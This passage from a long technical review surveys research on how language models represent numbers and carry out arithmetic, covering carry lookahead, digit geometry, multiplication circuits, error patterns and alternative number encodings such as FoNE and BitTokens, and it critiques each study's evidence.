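A model may not use the pieces of a number together, even when they are readable together. In Zhu and colleagues' patching test on 5678, Mistral used only the current digit. To add 4,876, a model may never need a single vector for the whole number, because attention can fetch each chunk from its own position.

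### Looking ahead for the carry

When the answer to an addition is 8,034, a model that writes one digit per token has to write the 8 first. The thousands digits being added sum to 7, so the 8 requires a carry from the hundreds. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so they produce that carry only if they receive one from the tens, which they do because 7 + 5 = 12. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on digits two places to its right.

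Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to t, and the largest carry that could reach that column is m, the model's carry is one of

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the two differ, the model guesses. With two numbers, m is 1, and the model has to guess only when t = 9.

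In sums of two three-digit numbers, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B got the first digit wrong mainly in these cases, whether or not there was a carry. Adding more numbers allows larger carries, which make more sums ambiguous. For four numbers, m is 3, so the model has to guess whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9. Both models' accuracy fell roughly as the rule predicts, and somewhat more than predicted for eight or more numbers.

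However, the models seem to use slightly more than one digit of lookahead. The researchers predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit when adding two numbers, close to what they measured, but they treat all 19 possible values of t as equally likely. Of the 100 digit pairs, 10 give t = 9, the most common value, so the rule should give about 95%. Always assuming no carry when t = 9, the better guess in their data, would raise this to about 96%. Gemma reached 97.1%, and 98.0% with one worked example in the prompt.

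Their probes are weaker evidence than the errors. Just before Gemma and Mistral wrote the hundreds digit, a linear probe identified the units digit correctly less than 24% of the time at every layer. But the hundreds digit depends on the units only through the carry. Even if a model encoded that carry perfectly and nothing else about the units digit, the best possible guess at the digit would be right only 19% of the time.

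Llama 3 8B writes three digits as one token, and probes could read all three before the model wrote them. Yet it had the same difficulty with carries between these three-digit chunks. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry into the first chunk starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. In sums like this, accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first chunk.

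One reason for the short lookahead may be that training rewards a model only for its next token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition and chose the tokens for inputs and answers separately. When the answers were written digit by digit, units first, probes at the "=" could read only the units. With the hundreds first, later digits became partly readable:

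| Inputs | Probe accuracy for the tens | Probe accuracy for the units |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| One token per number | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Models therefore learn to look ahead somewhat when the current digit requires it, and the second row suggests that they can look more than one digit ahead. The researchers conclude that the answer's tokens matter much more than the input's. Their conclusion holds for which digits are readable in the units-first models, but the table shows that input tokens can matter too.

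Large models have a similar pattern. The digit-specific neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 also exist in OLMo 2 7B, which also writes three-digit numbers as single tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, 70 to 90% of the neurons per layer responded to the hundreds digits from layer 28, where the inputs reach the last token. A large group responded to the tens digits but shrank drastically after layer 31, and no group responded to the units digits. This fits a one-digit lookahead, but none of the test sums involved a carry, so they could not have revealed a neuron that detects carries from the units.

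### The geometry of each answer digit

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the vectors from which Qwen3-4B produces each digit when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They focused mainly on the last layer and the fifth digit of the answer. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster split into three bands, for carries of 0, 1 and 2 into the column. Vectors with the same column sum before the carry formed a path across clusters. For a sum of 3, the path ran from digit 3 with no carry to digit 4 with a carry of 1 and digit 5 with a carry of 2. Vectors for wrong answers lay mostly between clusters, and 93% of the wrong digits in a test sample were off by one.

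Position along the path followed a quantity that Wen and colleagues call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the thousands digit of 4,876 + 3,158, it is 0.9 + 0.12 + 0.014 = 1.034, only just enough for a carry of 1.

If the model estimates Φ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

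Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. They did, and the formula fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80 and σ ≈ 0.05. With that σ, a column with Φ = 1.034 would go wrong about a quarter of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B had similar error patterns.

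Wen and colleagues attribute σ to noise inside the network, but a short lookahead would have much the same effect. For three numbers with random digits, the digits beyond the next column contribute an amount to Φ that has a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that read the next column exactly and assumed an average value for the rest would make errors of this size. For four and five numbers, the same calculation gives about 0.06, but the fitted values of σ are 0.12 and 0.25, so there must also be another source of error. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the next column fixed and changing only the digits beyond it.

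The carry is the main source of error. When the researchers rebuilt the answer from probes for the column sum and the carry, 86.7% of digits were correct. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. Both quantities abruptly became readable at layer 24 of 36.

The causal evidence is weaker. Pushing a vector along one of the paths changed the digit, and vectors near a boundary needed a smaller push. But these pushes were made in the last layer, where moving a vector towards the cluster for 5 almost automatically raises the logit of 5.

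Wen and colleagues also report that the clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, unlike on a digit circle, where they would be neighbours. UMAP distorts large distances, so the plot alone can't rule out a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used PCA instead and found a circle of answer digits in Gemma 2 2B at layer 25 but not at layer 15. The lack of errors between 9 and 0 may also have a simpler cause. Once the model has correctly started 8,034 with an 8, it has already included the carry out of the hundreds, so the next digit can't be 9.

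### Multiplying digit by digit

In multiplication, carries can be much larger than 1, and a middle digit depends on many pairs of input digits. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the inputs, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. The total for column k is

ĉ_k = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1).

The last digit of each total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next total. For 76 × 58, the totals are 48, then 56 + 30 + 4 = 90, then 35 + 9 = 44, which gives 4,408.

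*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares two-layer transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first. Models trained the ordinary way got less than 1% of answers completely right, even with twelve layers. Another model, trained on examples with written-out steps that the researchers gradually removed, got 100% right without writing any steps.

The successful model splits the computation across several token positions. In the first layer, each attention head reads one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at an intermediate token. When the model produces an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, these include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂.

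If a head gives a share α of its attention to the first digit, its output is roughly

αA + (1 − α)B,

where A and B are the vectors it copies from the two digits. All possible outputs form clusters within clusters: the first digit selects a cluster, and the second selects a point in a smaller copy of the same shape. This stores the pair rather than the product. Unless α is one half, 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 have different positions, so later parts of the network still have to convert both into 21.

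The digits lie on the pentagonal prism described earlier. A constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 fit the final vectors with a median R² of 0.99. The median for the embeddings is 0.84, which is a weaker result than it seems because the same waves would explain about 0.56 of the variance of ten random values.

With ordinary training, the model learns the first two digits and the last one quickly, then the third, but never the four between the third and the last. Those four digits still produce a training signal, but their error stops falling. The researchers conclude that the model gets stuck in a solution that doesn't connect the distant digits. A two-layer model reached 99% accuracy when they also trained two attention heads to predict ĉ_k.

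*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant connections between digits arise only because the digits are written in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step is local, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply integers.

Even putting spaces between digits can help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication, with the most significant digit first and no written intermediate steps. Accuracy was 1% without the spaces and 78 to 89% in three runs with them. The researchers suggest that a space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

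At these spaces, the carry, which can be as large as 30, appears as an angle on a ring. For one middle digit, the researchers took the vector at the space, just before the last layer, and replaced it with one from a problem that had a different carry but almost always the same sum of digit products. The digit changed by the expected amount in 95 to 100% of cases. Because the rest of the column stayed fixed, the column total ĉ_k changed along with the carry, so the ring might encode that total instead. In the language models that Kumar and colleagues studied, the shape that best fit the carry in multiplication was a ribbon, which also winds round as the value grows.

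### What carries over from single tokens

The periodic codes carry over to digits and chunks, but there is no comparable evidence for a helix that covers the whole of a number such as 4,876. Models also still combine approximate size with exact remainders, but in a different way. When the sum is a single token, the model uses a rough estimate of its size to choose between answers such as 75, 85 and 95. When the model writes the sum digit by digit, it computes each column sum almost exactly and uses a rough estimate of everything to the right to decide the carry. The typical mistake is then off by 1 in some column, whereas in a single-token sum the answer is typically off by 10.

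It is less clear whether the same circuits add numbers that span several tokens. Researchers found the addition neurons in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B using sums that fit in one token. They could test longer sums by splitting each number in 4,876 + 3,158 into three-digit chunks from the right, then replacing the vector at "876" with the one for "476". The answer should change from 8,034 to 7,634. If it changed to 8,634, the chunk's vector would determine the last three digits, but the carry would come from somewhere else.

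## Where do the encodings fail, and do better ones help?

How well a language model calculates depends heavily on whether it can write out steps. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly, even with little or no written reasoning. Multiplication and division were much harder, and without long reasoning no model scored above 60% on a measure of roughly what share of the 15 digits are right before the first error. Long reasoning helped a lot, but a single calculation took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. A model can avoid this by using a calculator or a few lines of code, provided it sets up the right calculation. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all eight and can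 probably do better.

Smaller and older models still make enough mistakes on easy problems for researchers to trace where they come from.

### Answers that are off by 10

About three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numeric answers to sums below 100 are off by exactly 10, more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to how GPT-J turns the helix for a+b into logits. The logits have a strong period of 10 and favour smaller answers. They think this bias is also why GPT-J makes most of its mistakes on large numbers. They rejected missed carries as the cause because answers 10 too low are no more common when the sum needs a carry. Missed carries also can't explain the answers 10 too high.

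Even a slight bias could make −10 the more common error. In the earlier example of waves adding up for 47+38, 85 scored only 0.05 higher than 75. A downward slope of 0.006 per unit would raise 75 by 0.06 relative to 85, enough to overtake it. The same slope would raise 84 by only 0.006, too little to close its much larger gap.

The error could still come from the helix, despite the evidence against missed carries. If the middle layers place the sum 36 degrees too low on the period-100 circle but correctly on the circles with shorter periods, the answer will also be 10 too low, whatever the units digits are. Researchers could test this by reading the sum's position on the period-100 circle when GPT-J answers 75 instead of 85. A position near 85 would mean the error arises in the later layers.

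In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found similar errors in other models, using sums of two numbers up to 260:

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 (2023) | 4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | none | 100% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | none | 100% |
| PaLM-2 (2023) | none | 87% |

If the errors were random, only about 10% would be multiples of 10. The three closed models did well on the task, so their percentages may be based on only a few errors. The pattern also fits encoding each digit separately.

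Other errors arise elsewhere. When models write sums digit by digit, most of their mistakes are in the carries. On questions about months, Llama 3.1 8B often gets the sum right but then names the wrong month.

### Embeddings that stray from the pattern

An error can also start at the input, if a number's embedding is imprecise. In 2025, Kadlčík and colleagues checked whether models make more mistakes with numbers that a sinusoidal probe decodes incorrectly. The share of wrong additions that contained such a number ranged from 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B.

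These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many numbers the probe misreads in each model. We can work out the shares expected by chance for Llama 3 1B, where the probe misreads 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number they include. It appears in about 0.4% of all additions but 4.6% of the wrong ones, more than 11 times the share expected by chance. The subtractions used numbers up to 999, so they include 4, 977 and 999. These appear in about 0.6% of all subtractions and 0.4% of the wrong ones, so there is no sign of a link between misread numbers and wrong subtractions.

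Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust each embedding to fit the probe's pattern better. On problems with one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication.

This suggests that imprecise embeddings cause some errors. But about three quarters of the addition errors remained, even though the adjusted embeddings were the model's worst for numbers. The researchers call the scale of the experiment anecdotal. A useful control would be to adjust four embeddings that the probe already reads correctly and see whether accuracy also rises.

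Other evidence also suggests that most errors arise after the embeddings. In Llama 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, the same attention heads were active for right and wrong answers, and the main difference was that the models gave lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. OLMo 2 32B adds almost perfectly even though its embeddings barely follow the pattern, so irregular embeddings don't have to cause errors.

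### Comparisons that a probe can read but the model gets wrong

Many models are worse at comparing two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, than two in the same notation. The models that Yuchi and colleagues tested compared same-notation pairs perfectly. The researchers gave each model one worked example with a mixed pair, then asked about other pairs. They also trained a linear classifier to identify the larger number from the vector at the end of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct comparisons for five of the seven open models and the average for all seven.

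| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average of all seven | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

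The larger GPT-4.1, from 2025, answered 94.2% correctly with the same single example. Its vectors aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can probe it.

The gap between the first two columns overstates how much encoded information the models fail to use, because the probe was trained on many such comparisons while the models were given only one example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whatever the numbers were. Fine-tuning the models on the task closes most of the gap, so their main difficulty was turning the encoded information into an answer, not encoding the numbers.

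The probe might also do part of the comparison itself by subtracting one size from the other. But in four of the seven models, it was much better on close pairs than a second probe that estimated the ratio between the two numbers, so these models have probably made the comparison by the end of the question.

For the last column, Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and the probe together by minimising

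L = L_text + 0.02 · L_probe,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and L_probe is the classifier's loss, measured about 90% of the way through the layers. This raised accuracy by a further 3.2 points on average, although Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. They conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers.

However, L_probe rewards the model for representing which number is larger, which is the answer to the question. When the researchers instead added a loss that rewards accurate number sizes, performance didn't improve. The gain therefore seems to come from more training on the comparison rather than from a more precise number line.

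### Sums longer than those in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a language model can add well on the kinds of sums it trained on without having learned addition. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that no finite record of use determines a rule. In his example, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever a number is 57 or more.

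They fine-tuned several pretrained models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Longest in training | Version | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 6 digits | Text only | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | | Column decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
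| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | 15 digits | Text only | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | | Added encoding | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 20 digits | Text only | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | | Added encoding | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| | | Abacus positions | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

The "added encoding" is a hand-built vector for the whole number x, which the model adds to the embedding of each of the number's tokens:

num(x) = W·φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e_sign(x).

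Here φ(x) contains a cosine and a sine for each power-of-ten period from 10⁻³ to 10¹². W is a learned matrix, and e_sign marks the number as positive or negative. The encoding combines circles with a logarithmic measure of size, much like the codes researchers have found in pretrained models. The column decoder replaces the number's tokens with a similar vector, gives the model the digits aligned in columns, and produces the answer starting with the units digit.

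Both methods help with slightly longer numbers, but accuracy still collapses three or four digits past the training range. The column decoder's results on longer numbers were nearly identical for GPT-2 small and two other small models (58 to 59%, then about 1.4%), which suggests that the limit comes from the numerical parts the models share rather than from the language models themselves.

In Llama 3.2 1B, Barman and colleagues also probed the vector at the point where the answer begins, using numbers from 0 to 999:

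| Remainder | Guessing | Text only | Added encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, divided by 10 | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Second number, divided by 10 | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Sum, divided by 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| Sum, divided by 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| Sum, divided by 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Sum, divided by 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

In the text-only model, the remainders of the two numbers are readable, but those of their sum are nearly absent. Yet this model gets 94% of sums within its training range right, so it must work out the last digit somewhere. Part of the explanation may be that Llama splits answers of 1,000 or more into two tokens, so it doesn't need the units digit until the second. About half of the sums in the probe's test are that large. Feucht and colleagues could reliably read the sum's remainders in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such fine-tuning,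 so the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

With the added encoding, the sum's last digit is more readable than the 84.8% suggests, because the remainders for 2 and 5 together determine it and each of those two probes is right at least 95.8% of the time. A reading that is typically off by about 4 would also produce the low score for 100, so the vector may still contain the sum's approximate position on the long circle.

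Barman and colleagues conclude that readable numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers. They add that their test requires a model both to represent longer numbers and to apply the addition procedure to them, and that the probes don't fully separate these abilities. The probes used numbers of up to three digits, whereas Llama's failures begin at 16 digits, so the remainders might be unreadable in the sums that Llama gets wrong.

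The encoding's periods may also be too short for large numbers. With the default periods, two numbers that differ by 10¹² share a point on every circle, so only the logarithm can separate them. The encoding therefore can't supply the exact leading digits of numbers with 16 or more digits, although the ordinary tokens still contain them.

The Abacus version marks each digit's column and uses no Fourier features. With Qwen3-0.6B, it is less accurate than the added encoding within the training range but more than three times as accurate on the longest numbers. Much of the difficulty with longer numbers therefore seems to come from lining up the digits.

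Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, a procedure for adding column by column and asked it to record every step, with its thinking mode off. On 35-digit numbers, it answered 39% of the problems correctly with the procedure, 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it wrote its own steps. But across all the lengths they tested, it recorded the right new carry in only 49% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its own recorded steps. The rule may have helped somewhat, but the model evidently didn't get most of its answers by following it.

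### Building the circles in

If pretrained models learn circles imperfectly, one could supply exact ones. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Fourier Number Embedding, which turns a number of any length into a single token. The embedding has one circle for each digit position, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, plus circles with periods 1, 0.1 and so on for numbers with decimals. The method puts the circles' coordinates in a vector, fills the rest of the vector with zeros and adds the vector to the embedding of a special number token.

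For each digit of the answer, the method compares two entries of the model's final vector with ten points on a circle, one per digit value, and picks the digit whose point is closest. The model produces all the digits at once. The input encoding also uses circles, but positions on them vary smoothly instead of moving in steps.

Zhou and colleagues trained networks with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture from random starting values, separately for each kind of problem. The table shows the networks' accuracy with several encodings. xVal is an earlier single-token method that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, so numbers lie along a line.

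| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3's own tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

On addition tasks, the largest benefit is that models need fewer training examples. On six-digit decimals, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 examples, while the ordinary tokenizers needed 409,600.

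Adding circles for 2 and 5 to each of FoNE's circles for 10 made almost no difference. This fits the idea that pretrained models use these extra circles to correct errors, because FoNE's input circles are exact and leave little to correct.

FoNE can also handle long numbers. Zhou and colleagues split 60-digit numbers into groups of five digits and joined the groups' codes into one vector. An eight-layer transformer then added the numbers in a single pass with an average accuracy of 97.4%. It had trained on 60-digit addition, so this doesn't show that FoNE extends to unseen lengths. They also used FoNE to encode the individual digits in the Abacus method, training on numbers of up to ten digits and testing on numbers of up to 50. The combination did better than Abacus alone in every run they report.

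### Why circles suit addition better than multiplication

A network adds numbers on a circle by adding their angles, and the answer's position on each circle depends only on the inputs' positions on that circle. Multiplication has no such simple rule. On the period-10 circle, 38 is at 288 degrees, and the product 47 × 38 is at 47 times that angle, or 13,536 degrees. Removing the full turns leaves 216 degrees, which is the position of 6, the last digit of 1,786. An error of 1 degree in the position of 38 becomes an error of 47 degrees in the position of the product, more than the 36 degrees between neighboring digits.

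To get the last digit, the network can multiply by 7 instead of 47, which keeps the error smaller. Higher digits need larger multipliers and information from more circles. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to convert the circles into digits, multiply the digits, carry, and convert the result back into circles. They also give a proof that every circle of the product depends on many circles of each input. For whole numbers this claim is too strong, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the inputs, but it holds for the higher digits.

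Encoding the logarithm of each number on circles would make multiplication easy, because log xy = log x + log y, but it would make addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried to combine both encodings in one model but didn't succeed.

They instead developed BitTokens, which encode a number as the 64 bits computers use to store decimals. Eleven of these bits hold an exponent, which gives the number's rough size on a logarithmic scale, and 52 hold its exact digits in binary. To help with division, BitTokens also include the bits of the number's reciprocal. Small GPT-2-style models trained on several tasks at once learned addition with FoNE but struggled with multiplication and division, while models using BitTokens were nearly perfect on all three. These problems had up to 15 significant digits, which may be why FoNE did much worse at multiplication here than in its developers' own tests.

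### Was representation the bottleneck?

The representation clearly matters for small networks that learn arithmetic from scratch, as Zhou and colleagues found when they gave GPT-2-small pretrained number embeddings. The comparison between FoNE and tokenizers is less clear, because FoNE changes the encoding, the number of tokens and the way the model produces answers all at once.

Comparing FoNE with another single-token code comes closer to isolating the effect of the encoding. Zhou and colleagues also stored each digit as a plain value in its own entry, so that 567 becomes (5, 6, 7). This code reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the training data, and FoNE did better after six. FoNE's circles are therefore much easier to learn from, but a network can reach nearly the same accuracy without them.

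In Kreitner and colleagues' experiments, every encoding did substantially better when the training problems became harder gradually. Ordinary tokenizers beat all the single-token codes at calculating the mean of several numbers. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra passes a model makes through the network when it writes an answer as several tokens.

These results don't show that pretrained models would calculate much better with exact circles, since most of them already have number embeddings that a probe can read almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues leave adding FoNE to such models for future work. Barman and colleagues came closest to testing this with their added encoding. On lengths seen in training, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76% to 98.5%, but the larger Lucie-7B's only from 98.6% to 99.1%.

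Even in Qwen's case, the encoding may not be what caused the improvement. Barman and colleagues also trained the models with the added encoding to predict the answer's length and its carries, which the text-only models didn't have to do. Researchers could separate the two changes by training one model with only the encoding and another with only the extra predictions. If the second did as well as the model with both, then the text-only models had lacked practice with carries rather than a better encoding.
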